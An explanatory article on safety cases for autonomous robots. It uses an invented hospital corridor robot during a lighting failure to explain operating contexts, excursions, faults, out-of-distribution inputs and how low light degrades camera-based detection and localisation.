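# When a safety-critical robot leaves its intended operating conditions: lighting failure and other excursions

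## Safety cases and the operating context of a robot

A safety-critical robot is a machine that acts partly on its own decisions and can injure someone when it acts wrongly. Examples include driverless cars, hospital delivery robots, inspection drones and some of the machines that handle nuclear waste. The makers of such a robot can show only that it is safe under stated conditions, such as below a certain speed or within a certain range of light. These conditions, together with the robot's tasks and the situations it may encounter, make up its operating context. Sooner or later the robot will leave that context, and the time it spends outside is an excursion, whether or not the robot has detected the change.

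Loss of lighting is a useful example because it can make a robot dangerous even when no part of it has failed. If the lights go out while a robot is driving down a corridor, its motors, computer and camera keep working, but the camera images may no longer show a person standing in the way. The robot's response in the next second or two depends on work its makers finished long before, so they need to have shown in advance how it will behave.

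The corridor robot is an invented example. It carries supplies along a windowless hospital corridor and relies on a camera-based detector to find people. Light levels are in lux, the unit of illuminance (the amount of light falling on a surface).

| The corridor robot | Figure |
|---|---|
| Driving speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Braking deceleration | 1 m/s² |
| Light range in which its makers have validated the person detector | 100 to 1,000 lux |
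| Normal light in the corridor | 200 lux |
| Light in the corridor under emergency lighting | 1 lux |
| Other sensors that detect people at a distance | none |

Once the brakes engage, the robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop (speed divided by deceleration) and travels 1.125 metres in that time (speed squared divided by twice the deceleration). Normal lighting is twice the minimum level at which the makers have validated the detector, and emergency lighting is a hundredth of that minimum.

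### Hazard, risk and the safety case

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, explains the difference with spilled water. A wet floor is a slipping hazard, and a barrier that keeps people out minimises the risk without removing the hazard. OPSS, the British office for product safety, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm. The corridor robot is a hazard because it is a heavy object moving among people. A power cut makes a collision more likely without changing the robot's weight or speed, so the risk rises while the hazard stays the same.

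Makers write a safety case to persuade others that the risk is acceptable. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) adopt a common definition, in which a safety case sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument's conclusion is a claim, meaning a statement that is either true or false, such as "The corridor robot stops before it reaches a person in its path." The evidence might be one report on the detector and another on the brakes. Neither report is enough alone, so the argument has to connect them: the detector finds a person at a greater distance than the robot needs to stop, the brakes respond to the detection, and therefore the robot stops in time. A reviewer can accept both reports and still challenge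 the reasoning, for instance by asking about someone who steps out of a doorway one metre ahead.

The definition leaves open how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues assume an acceptable answer and note that finding one is difficult. People may tolerate less risk from an autonomous machine than from the same machine under human control, so comparing the two directly may not show whether the autonomous machine is safe enough.

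Safety cases have a long history in several industries, and regulators are now extending them to driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 the vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. After sale, manufacturers must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road.

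### How to read a claim tree

A safety argument soon grows too large to follow in prose, so many engineers draw it as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out six core elements, each with its own shape.

| Element | Shape | Example for the corridor robot |
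|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The robot stops before it reaches a person in its path |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | Argument over detection and braking |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report of detector tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Light in the corridor is between 100 and 1,000 lux |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nobody steps out within the robot's stopping distance |
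| Justification | Oval marked J | Detection and braking together determine where the robot stops |

An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The reader follows each branch from the top down to the evidence at its end. No claim may support itself, even indirectly.

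Two of these elements, assumptions and contexts, need care. An assumption in GSN is a statement that the writer has deliberately left unsupported, so the oval marked A in the table shows a gap in the argument, which the reviewer with the doorway question would examine first. A context limits the scope of a claim and automatically applies to the whole argument beneath it. SCSC also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true. The notation is useful because it lets other people see the reasoning and dispute it.

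All the evidence under the example claim applies to a corridor lit at 100 to 1,000 lux. If the lights fail and the level drops to 1 lux, the claim might still be true, because the detector might work in near-darkness. But nobody has shown that it does, so the tree no longer supports the claim.

### What belongs in the operating context

SACE defines the operating context first because so much depends on it. Hawkins and colleagues divide the context into three parts. Autonomous capabilities are what the robot does without a person; in their example, an office delivery robot needs a human operator to load its packages. The operational domain model (ODM) describes the surroundings in which the robot can use those capabilities safely, such as floors, walls, people, weather and light. Operating scenarios are sequences of events within those surroundings, such as a robot and a member of staff approaching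 the same right-angled bend from opposite directions.

The parts of the operating context depend on one another. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* (Osborne and Hawkins) gives the example of an airport shuttle whose front-mounted lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, has failed. An analyst cannot judge how serious the failure is without knowing what the shuttle is doing, what is around it, and whether it is about to cross a junction or a pedestrian crossing. Moving an unchanged machine to another site can have as large an effect as a failure. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a humanoid robot that works as a carer in a retirement home and, physically unchanged, in a factory. The hazards and the measures against them differ between the two places, so a safety case that was sound for the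 factory would be no use in the home.

SACE's format for recording hazardous scenarios has the same dependence. Each entry combines an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the robot. For the corridor robot, an entry might say that the robot is following its planned path, a person is standing in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues leave out the robot's mistaken belief that the path is clear, because they count it as a possible cause of the scenario. Darkness can cause that belief, but an analyst whose ODM omits light has little to prompt them to consider it.

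For road vehicles the usual term is operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it, following the engineering body SAE, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. McDermid and colleagues say ODM because their approach covers more than road vehicles. Osborne and Hawkins give a further reason, that the older term has become unreliable. They list six published definitions of an ODD, one of which includes everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road. Under that definition, a blackout is part of the ODD and an excursion is impossible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) forms the ODD by combining descriptions of the environment and the system. These differences matter because whoever sets the boundary also decides which events need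 a separate argument.

### How much detail is enough

An ODM can list the right things but describe them too coarsely. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose ODM lists "walls" and "doors". Lidar may fail to detect a translucent wall, so the ODM also has to record what the walls are made of. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children and adults separately rather than as "people". The distinction matters because, according to their analysis of collisions with a robot, an impact that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones.

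Light needs the same treatment. One of the guidance's example scenes is an office with furniture, a corridor and "artificial lighting", with no light level given. This omission is harmless in an illustration but would be a serious mistake in the corridor robot's ODM, because emergency lamps are also artificial lighting. If a power cut left the corridor at 1 lux, it would still fit the description, and the robot would still be within its documented operating context.

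Even an ordinary evening could take the robot outside its validated range of 100 to 1,000 lux. DIAL's *Standard values for hospitals* lists the European standard EN 12464-1's minimum light levels for hospital corridors as 200 lux by day and 50 lux at night. A hospital that dims its corridor to the night value complies with the standard but leaves the robot with half the light its detector requires. Other parts of a building raise a similar problem. TRILUX's *Corridors, staircases, day rooms*, a lighting manufacturer's guide, gives 100 lux as the usual requirement for traffic routes, which is the bottom of the validated range and leaves no margin for an ageing lamp. Specifying "100 to 1,000 lux" in the ODM, rather than "artificial lighting", makes it possible to spot both problems before the robot starts work.

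A model of the operating context can also be too detailed. Osborne and Hawkins reject a model that would classify every conceivable object by size, colour, texture and clothing. The number of combinations grows very quickly, most of them have no bearing on safety, and designers may end up building abilities the robot does not need. They prefer to begin with a rough model and add detail only where safety analysis or a design decision requires it.

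Osborne and Hawkins tried this on a delivery robot at York that had to work at all light levels. The first ODM covered little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Once the team had chosen sensors, it added values for the brightness, angle and colour temperature of the light, along with three objects that were hard for the sensors to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three under every lighting condition. The team concluded that without light the robot needed at least its lidar and its point cloud (a three-dimensional map of measured points) to detect static objects, and it added a threshold at 11 lux to the ODM. Osborne and Hawkins acknowledge that they studied one robot in one building. The 11 lux threshold is specific to that robot's equipment. The corridor robot's limit is about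 nine times higher because it has different sensors and different test evidence, so no single light level can be used as a safe limit for all robots.

### One claim for inside, another for outside

SACE came out of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) presented it as the first methodology to set out a detailed process for building a safety case for an autonomous system. Version 1.1 followed in July 2026 and mainly revised the material on verification. The process has eight stages, which engineers repeat as the design changes:

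1. Define the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the robot must behave to keep those scenarios under control.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Check that the design meets them.
6. Manage hazardous failures that the design itself may introduce.
7. Provide for operation outside the context.
8. Verify the result.

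All of this happens before deployment and supplements ordinary safety engineering. Separate York guidance covers components that use machine learning.

The top-level claim of the resulting safety case, which SACE labels G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The strategy beneath it splits the argument into two parts.

- **G0:** the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
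  - **G1:** it is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context.
  - **G7:** it remains sufficiently safe outside that context.

Most of the familiar work of safety engineering supports G1, which covers only the part of the robot's life spent in its intended operating conditions. G0 covers the robot's whole life, so G1 cannot establish it alone if the robot spends any time outside those conditions. G7 is needed for this reason, even though the makers never intend the robot to work on its own there. Some of the time outside may be planned, as when a person takes over and drives the robot by hand, and the rest consists of excursions. McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay within their ODM, and Osborne and Hawkins call leaving it inevitable.

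A robot can leave its intended operating conditions for ordinary reasons. Hawkins and colleagues describe a flash flood that overtakes a car with no chance to avoid it, and a farm robot, approved for rain but not for snow, that is working when the rain gradually turns to sleet. In other cases the robot detects the boundary too late, or detects it in time but no operator is ready to take control. For road vehicles, BSI (2023) uses a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where a vehicle will be deployed, and notes that some of these may lie outside its operational design domain (ODD).

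Widening the corridor robot's ODM on paper would move the blackout problem from G7 to G1 without solving it. If the makers wrote "0 to 1,000 lux" in the ODM, a blackout would fall inside it, and they would then have to show that the robot does its job safely throughout that range, including in total darkness. They have no evidence for that, because the robot cannot detect people at a distance without light. Better sensors might justify a wider ODM.

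Another proposal is to have the robot stop at the boundary of its operating context, so that it never operates beyond it. This might work at a stationary boundary, such as a doorway into a darker ward, if the robot starts braking early enough. In a power cut, however, the robot has no warning. The corridor robot is travelling at 1.5 m/s when the light drops from 200 lux to 1, which immediately puts it outside its operating context. Even if it detected the change and braked instantly, it would travel 1.125 metres through a dark corridor with a detector that nobody has validated for the dark. G1 cannot justify the robot's safety over that distance, so its makers need a separate argument.

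## What counts as an excursion, and how it differs from a fault

An excursion begins when any condition leaves the limits of the operating context and ends when every condition is back within them. Formally, the robot is in an excursion at time t if its situation c(t) is not in C, the set of situations in the operating context. For the corridor robot, light below 100 lux or above 1,000 lux is an excursion. Planned manual driving does not count as an excursion.

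Suppose the lights fail for ten minutes, and the robot detects the change after two seconds and stops. The excursion lasts the full ten minutes, including the two seconds before detection and the time the robot stands still. If a strip of tape covers the robot's light sensor in a well-lit corridor, the robot may respond as though the corridor were dark, but there is no excursion.

An excursion can be harmless. At 90 lux, the person detector might still work perfectly and the corridor might be empty. An excursion can also have nothing to do with light. If staff hitched a laundry trolley to the robot at 200 lux, it would be outside its operating context because towing is not one of its tasks.

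### Faults and performance limits

A fault is a defect in the robot itself, such as a broken wire or a programming error. Faults and excursions can occur separately or together.

| | No fault in the robot | Fault in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the operating context | Normal driving at 200 lux | A wheel sensor fails at 200 lux |
| Outside the operating context | The corridor lights fail | The corridor lights fail while the wheel sensor is broken |

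A fault can cause an excursion. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, note that a system may leave its operational design domain (ODD) because of an unpredicted event or its own failure.

A robot can be dangerous even when it has no fault and is inside its operating context. For example, a detector can miss a person in dark clothes standing against a dark door at 120 lux because the contrast is too low, even though the camera works and the light is within range. For road vehicles, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers performance limits like this one. It complements the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems.

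ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a system's specification or limits to its technical capability. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. In the corridor, the insufficiency is the detector's weakness at low contrast, and the triggering condition is dark clothing against a dark door. Together they cause the robot to keep driving towards a person.

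The line between a functional insufficiency and a fault is partly a convention. ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It keeps the two separate because ISO 26262 covers departures from an intended function that is presumed safe, so the standard offers little help when the function itself is inadequate.

A performance limit can cause problems inside or outside the operating context. Because the camera performs poorly in low light, it may miss a person at 120 lux and will probably miss one at 1 lux. The makers have to address the 120 lux case under G1, the claim for operation inside the context, and the 1 lux case under G7, the claim for operation outside it. Thieme and colleagues describe a real incident from June 2022, when more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours until employees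 moved them. The cars were within their ODD, so a better plan for excursions would not have addressed the problem.

### Ingenuity's last flight

The loss of NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars is a well-documented excursion that appears to have begun without a component fault. Ingenuity estimated its position and speed from its measured acceleration and rotation. Small errors in such estimates accumulate quickly, so the helicopter corrected them using a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the software predicted where surface features such as rocks should appear in each picture, then adjusted its estimates based on the difference between the predicted and actual positions.

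Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed the Mars helicopter Ingenuity's navigation system for flat, pebbly ground and a programme of up to five flights. Ingenuity made 72. The last, on 18 January 2024, took place among steep sand ripples with few features to track. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features. By 32 seconds, Ingenuity was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

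Photographs indicate that the helicopter landed with a high sideways speed. JPL thinks the most likely scenario is that the impact on a slope tipped it so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped. The excursion therefore came before the damage. According to SpaceNews, project manager Teddy Tzanetos said at a briefing that the avionics, battery and sensors still worked afterwards.

The investigators had limited data and, according to SpaceNews, could not rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous flight had already weakened the blades. That flight had also run into navigation trouble and ended in an emergency landing with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design value. If that flight did damage the blades, Ingenuity began its last flight with a fault caused by an earlier excursion. The navigation trouble had begun on Flight 70, over what JPL's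 *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes as the widest stretch of relatively featureless terrain the helicopter had ever crossed.

Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, went wrong because a glitch lost one camera image and gave all the later ones inaccurate timestamps. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees, but it landed safely about 5 metres from its target. Bad estimates of motion disturbed both flights. Correct timestamps would have prevented the trouble in 2021 but would not have helped over bare sand, where the camera had too little to track.

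### Inputs unlike the training data

Engineers call an input to a person detector out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the images the detector was trained on. Being OOD therefore depends on the training data, whereas an excursion depends on the robot's surroundings and its safety case. The two are easy to confuse because a dark corridor may be both. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli separate them using nested regions.

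```
+----------------------------------------------+
| W: everything the robot could encounter      |
|  +----------------------------------------+  |
|  | C: the design domain                   |  |
|  |  +----------------------------------+  |  |
|  |  | M: what the model has learned    |  |  |
|  |  |  +----------------------------+  |  |  |
|  |  |  | B: gaps inside M           |  |  |  |
|  |  |  +----------------------------+  |  |  |
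|  |  +----------------------------------+  |  |
|  +----------------------------------------+  |
+----------------------------------------------+
```

Their own examples are traffic signs. The table adds a version of each for the corridor robot.

| Where the input lies | Traffic sign | Corridor robot | Excursion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for Europe | The corridor at 1 lux | Yes |
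| Inside C, outside M | A rare sign found in few training images | A person on crutches at 200 lux, when few training images show crutches | No |
| Inside B | A sign the model did not learn because of its training settings | A seated person at 200 lux, whom the detector misses although many training images show seated people | No |

The person on crutches is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input inside the design domain. If the detector misses that person, the makers cannot blame an excursion, because they claimed the robot was safe in those conditions.

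Researchers disagree about what to call the gaps in region B. Hodge, Paterson and Habli count them as OOD with respect to the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses OOD only for inputs outside the training distribution. It calls an input out of the model's scope if the model cannot handle it acceptably, whether or not the input is in that distribution. By that definition, the seated person is in distribution but out of scope.

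The nesting is also a simplification because, as Dario and colleagues point out, the training distribution and the ODD need not be related. They draw one inside the other because developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified. Suppose the corridor robot's training images include some taken at 60 lux, although its makers tested the detector only down to 100 lux. At 60 lux the robot is in an excursion, but even a perfect OOD detector would raise no alarm because the camera images resemble the training data.

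An out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm does not show what caused it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli note that the same kind of shift in the data can result from an equipment fault, such as a camera that produces blurred images, or an environmental change, such as unexpectedly thick fog.

### Six ways to end up outside

Hawkins and colleagues list six situations in which a robot may operate outside its ODM. Each has a version that involves lighting.

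| Situation in SACE | Lighting version for the corridor robot |
|---|---|
| Conditions change suddenly, without warning | The power fails and the light drops from 200 lux to 1 |
| The robot does not recognise the boundary | It enters a dim side corridor, but its light sensor is directly under a bright lamp |
| The boundary is ambiguous, poorly defined or has changed | The ODM requires 100 lux but does not specify whether on the floor or on a person's face |
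| The robot recognises the boundary too late | It checks the light every two seconds, so it may travel 3 metres before it detects a blackout |
| Nobody can take over, and continuing is the safest option | It is in a fire doorway, no operator answers, and it creeps forward so that the door can close |
| The robot is too slow to leave autonomous mode | An operator answers, but the robot drives itself for ten more seconds while the control link starts |

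Several of these six can occur in one incident, so they are not separate kinds of excursion. For example, the lights may fail suddenly, the robot may take two seconds to detect the failure, and then no operator may answer. An incident log with only one entry per excursion would omit most of what went wrong.

If the boundary is ambiguous, people may disagree about whether an excursion has happened. If the light measures 120 lux on the floor and 70 lux on a person's face, the robot is within its operating conditions under one reading of the ODM and outside them under another. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call for methods that distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model misrepresents that envelope. In the corridor example, the remedy is to rewrite the ODM.

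A robot can also start work outside its operating context, for example if a porter switches it on in the dark. ISO classes the equivalent on the road as driver misuse, whether or not the vehicle has a component to prevent it. Hawkins and colleagues attribute an autonomous start outside the ODM to a system error that should never happen. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the autonomous system responsible by default for staying inside the ODD. The robot's makers therefore need to state who or what prevents such a start, because the porter may assume that the robot checks the light and the makers may assume that the porter does.

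### Hard cases

The definition gives a clear answer for some lighting problems, and for others the answer depends on how the makers wrote the ODM.

| Event | Excursion? | Fault in the robot? | Analysis that should find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building's lights fail | Yes | No | Assessment of operation outside the ODM |
| The robot's own lamp fails | Depends on which light the ODM refers to | Yes | Failure analysis of the design |
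| The lights flicker | Yes, in each dip below 100 lux | No | Analysis of how the robot recognises the boundary |
| The lights dim over months | Yes, once they fall below 100 lux | No | Analysis of boundary values |
| Glare blinds the camera at 600 lux | No, unless the ODM limits glare | No | Analysis of triggering conditions |
| A power cut stops the lights, wireless network and doors | Yes | No | Common cause analysis |

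Suppose the makers add a lamp that lights the scene ahead to 150 lux so that the robot can enter a dark storeroom. If the ODM's minimum of 100 lux refers to all the light falling on the scene, a burnt-out lamp is a fault that also starts an excursion. If the ODM describes only the building's lighting and permits darkness, the lamp failure is only a fault, because the surroundings have not changed. ISO's definition of an ODD includes the condition of the driving system, such as its sensing capabilities, which supports counting the lamp failure as an excursion. Either approach can work if the person who finds the lamp failure tells whoever is planning for darkness.

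A flickering lamp that goes out for 0.2 seconds in every second would cause 3,600 excursions an hour, and the robot would travel 0.3 metres in the dark each time. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a robot that crosses the boundary of its operating conditions many times in a short period might treat itself as outside them for a minimum time. This would make its behaviour steadier, although by the definition it would still be back inside whenever the lamp was on.

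If the corridor lamps dim slowly, losing 5 lux a month from 200 lux, the light reaches the 100 lux limit after 20 months, and people there probably won't notice when it does. Hawkins and colleagues warn that sensors also drift with age, so the robot's light sensor might read too high as the lamps fade. The makers can foresee this before deployment, but someone has to measure the light during maintenance to find out when it happens.

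A builder's work lamp may shine straight into the camera while the corridor measures 600 lux, well within the permitted range. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists light glare among the triggering conditions that ISO 21448 covers. If the ODM also limited glare, the same event would count as an excursion, but the camera would perform no better.

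### Common causes and separate teams

A power cut that also stops the wireless network and the automatic doors is more serious than a lighting failure alone. The corridor robot then cannot detect people, call an operator or leave, even though every part of the robot works.

Treating these losses as independent would badly underestimate the risk. Suppose each of the three services is unavailable for one hour in 10,000. If the outages were independent, they would all be down together for one hour in a trillion, or about one hour every 114 million years. If power cuts cause all the outages, the services fail together for one hour in 10,000, which is nearly an hour every year.

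Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect engineers to look for common causes throughout the design process. ISO 21448 suggests analyzing functional dependencies and common triggering conditions, among other methods. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies both analyses to vehicle path-planning software. For the corridor robot, an analyst would check whether each safety measure still works without mains power. A plan to call an operator when the lights go out would fail that check if the call depends on the hospital's wireless network.

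When one team analyses the equipment and another analyses the environment, they can miss problems that involve both, because the equipment team may assume normal surroundings and the environment team may assume a working robot. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of moisture entering through a cracked lens and condensing. The crack is a hardware fault and the moisture comes from the environment, so neither team's analysis covers the whole problem. The same taxonomy includes faults that could fall under either standard, such as an ageing sensor losing its calibration, which each team might leave to the other. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) adds that unfamiliar conditions, component faults and deliberate attacks can all lead to the same failure, such as a robot responding only when no safe option remains.

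Separate specialists are still useful because faults and excursions often need different remedies. A second identical camera protects the corridor robot if the first one breaks, but neither camera can detect people in a blackout. The two teams could use their own methods but share one list of dangerous situations. The list would include "The robot cannot see a person ahead" once, with the broken camera, the failed lamp, the glare and the power cut listed as possible causes.

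## What loss of light does to a robot's perception

When the power fails and only emergency lighting remains, the corridor robot's camera receives a two-hundredth of its usual light. The camera can partly compensate by collecting light for longer or amplifying the signal, but a longer exposure blurs the image when the robot moves, and amplifying the signal amplifies the noise too. The software that finds people and tracks the robot's position then has less usable detail.

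### From photons to a noisy image

Each pixel in a camera converts photons (particles of light) into electrons during the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from one picture to the next. This variation is called shot noise. The camera's circuits add read noise, which stays the same size however little light there is. With read noise of r electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is:

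SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Suppose one pixel in the corridor robot's camera collects 1,000 electrons during a 5-millisecond (ms) exposure in normal light, with a read noise of 3 electrons.

| Light and exposure | Electrons collected | SNR from shot noise alone | SNR with read noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux, 5 ms | 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| 1 lux, 5 ms | 5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 lux, 33 ms | 33 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

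At 30 pictures a second, the longest possible exposure is 33 ms. This collects 6.6 times as much light as a 5 ms exposure, but the pixel still receives only about 3% of its original signal. The shot-noise SNR falls by a factor of √(200/6.6), or about 5.5. Recovering the full signal would take a one-second exposure, during which the robot would travel 1.5 metres.

Even a 33 ms exposure blurs the image noticeably. If the robot turns at 30 degrees per second, the camera sweeps through about one degree during the exposure. With 640 pixels across an 80-degree view, each point smears over about 8 pixels, compared with about 1 pixel for a 5 ms exposure. At a distance of 5 metres, one degree is about 9 centimetres, roughly the width of a forearm.

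The camera can also raise its gain, multiplying the signal before converting it to digital values. Faint differences in brightness are then less likely to round to the same value, but higher gain collects no extra light and amplifies the shot noise along with the signal.

How dark a picture is depends on the camera's lens, sensor and settings as well as the light level. In the robot experiments in *E-VLA* (2026), when the light at the camera was under 75 lux, most pixels had values below 20 on a scale of 0 to 255 and objects were barely visible. A hospital corridor at the 50 lux night minimum would also be below 75 lux.

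### Missed people

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, measured how a person detector's performance drops as light decreases. They took 500 well-lit images of people, reduced the number of electrons in each and added realistic noise. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed people, false alarms and badly placed boxes. They repeated the test with higher gain to compensate for the lost light.

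| Average electrons per pixel on the person | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 6,969 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 33 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Much of the loss therefore came from the pictures being dark, and less from noise. This may explain why scores did not decline on real photographs in the same dataset, where people at 3 to 34 electrons scored 0.32, slightly more than the brightest group. The corridor robot's detector might do better or worse at 33 electrons, but the comparison shows that its makers need to know how the camera sets its gain in a blackout.

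Drone detectors failed more completely in *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which darkened aerial search-and-rescue pictures and tested three common types of detector. The table gives the share of the 1,097 people in the SARD dataset that each one found. Each stop halves the light.

| Light lost | Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
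| 1.6 stops | 33% | 42% | 26% | 18% |
| 2.9 stops | 13% | 8% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 4.5 stops | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even at its longest exposure, the corridor robot's camera would get less light than the bottom row represents. But the simulation didn't brighten the darkened pictures, as a real camera usually would by raising its gain, so the zeros probably overstate the loss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried YOLOv11 on 300 real night pictures, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures showed city streets, unlike its training images, so darkness was not the only difficulty. Further training on moderately darkened pictures raised its result at the darkest simulated level from zero to 19%, but it still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real pictures.

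Tests on real roads also show heavy losses. In *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection*, Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues (2026) drove around Helsinki and Espoo at night and labelled 1,173 pedestrians in a test set. A standard YOLO11 detector found about 15% of them, and about 21% after training on more than 51,000 night images. Many of the pedestrians were far from the car, which makes detection harder at any time of day.

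A better detector cannot find a person who has left no usable trace in the image. For *A Paired RGB-Thermal Benchmark and the MaxSPD-YOLO Detector for Small Road-User Detection* (2026), three people labelled every road user they could see in colour images that had matching thermal images. They labelled 8,838 objects in the night training images, while the matching thermal images had 22,402 labelled objects. They found nothing to label in 81 night images whose thermal counterparts each had at least five labelled objects.

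Darkness affects some detectors much less. *Robust Component Detection for Flexible Manufacturing* (2025) reports that a factory parts detector was 94.2% accurate under intense light and 92.8% in the dark. Parts on a production line vary less than people in a corridor, so the task is easier. Training can also help. In *Embodied Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2025), a mobile robot detected an average of 35.67 objects in its laboratory's lowest light before its detector adapted to the surroundings, and 63.33 afterwards.

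### Lost position

Many robots use a camera to map their surroundings and estimate their own position at the same time, a task called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The software matches features such as corners and edges between pictures, but these features fade in the dark. In *Noctif3R*, Chauhan, Abhang and colleagues (2026) filmed a dark warehouse from a walking robot and measured the typical change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. This change fell from 0.690 with the lights on to 0.005 in the second-darkest recording.

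Exposure can decide whether a robot keeps track of its position. Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026), in *Confidently Lost*, recorded a four-legged robot walking a 24-metre route with the lights off and the camera's gain raised. Their SLAM software followed the route at exposures of 1/13 and 1/40 of a second. At 1/100 of a second it lost the robot's position, and two of its 539 attempts to recover it succeeded. At 1/200 of a second it was lost from the start. The longer exposures must have caused more blur, but on this walk the extra light mattered more. The test covered one route in one room, and a faster robot might get a different result.

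When Rajule and colleagues used enhancement software to brighten six other dark recordings afterwards, none produced a usable path, whereas two did without enhancement. The originals contained only about nine brightness levels, and the software turned the steps between them into false edges. Raising the gain before the camera digitises the image avoids some of this loss of detail.

SLAM systems also fail in different ways. Chauhan and colleagues tested several on nine very dark simulated sequences. Two older systems, ORB-SLAM3 and DSO, produced no path. DROID-SLAM, which uses machine learning, produced a complete path every time, but each was about as informative as guessing that the camera had stayed at the centre of its route. In a real video from a robot, 86.5% of the 1,178 frames were entirely black, yet DROID-SLAM and another learned system gave a position for every frame.

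In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) found a similar pattern in driving footage with simulated weather, noise and poor light. An older tracker often returned nothing, while two learned trackers kept giving estimates that were often wrong by more than 100 metres. The simulated lighting tests also didn't predict which learned tracker would be more accurate on a real evening drive. DROID-SLAM was more accurate by an average of 5.5 metres when brightness and contrast were changed, but less accurate by 10.9 metres on the real drive.

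Additional sensor data can reduce the problem. In indoor tests, the system in *Multimodal Fusion SLAM with Fourier Attention* (2025) had an average error of about 17 centimetres in the dark and 11 centimetres in changing light, whereas ORB-SLAM3 failed to track in both. If the corridor robot relied on its camera for both navigation and finding people, one power cut could disable both.

### When the lighting only partly fails

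Too much light can also degrade a camera's images. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists low illumination and sensor saturation (too much light for a pixel to measure) as separate causes of degraded images. A robot that passes a test in dim light might therefore still fail in glare.

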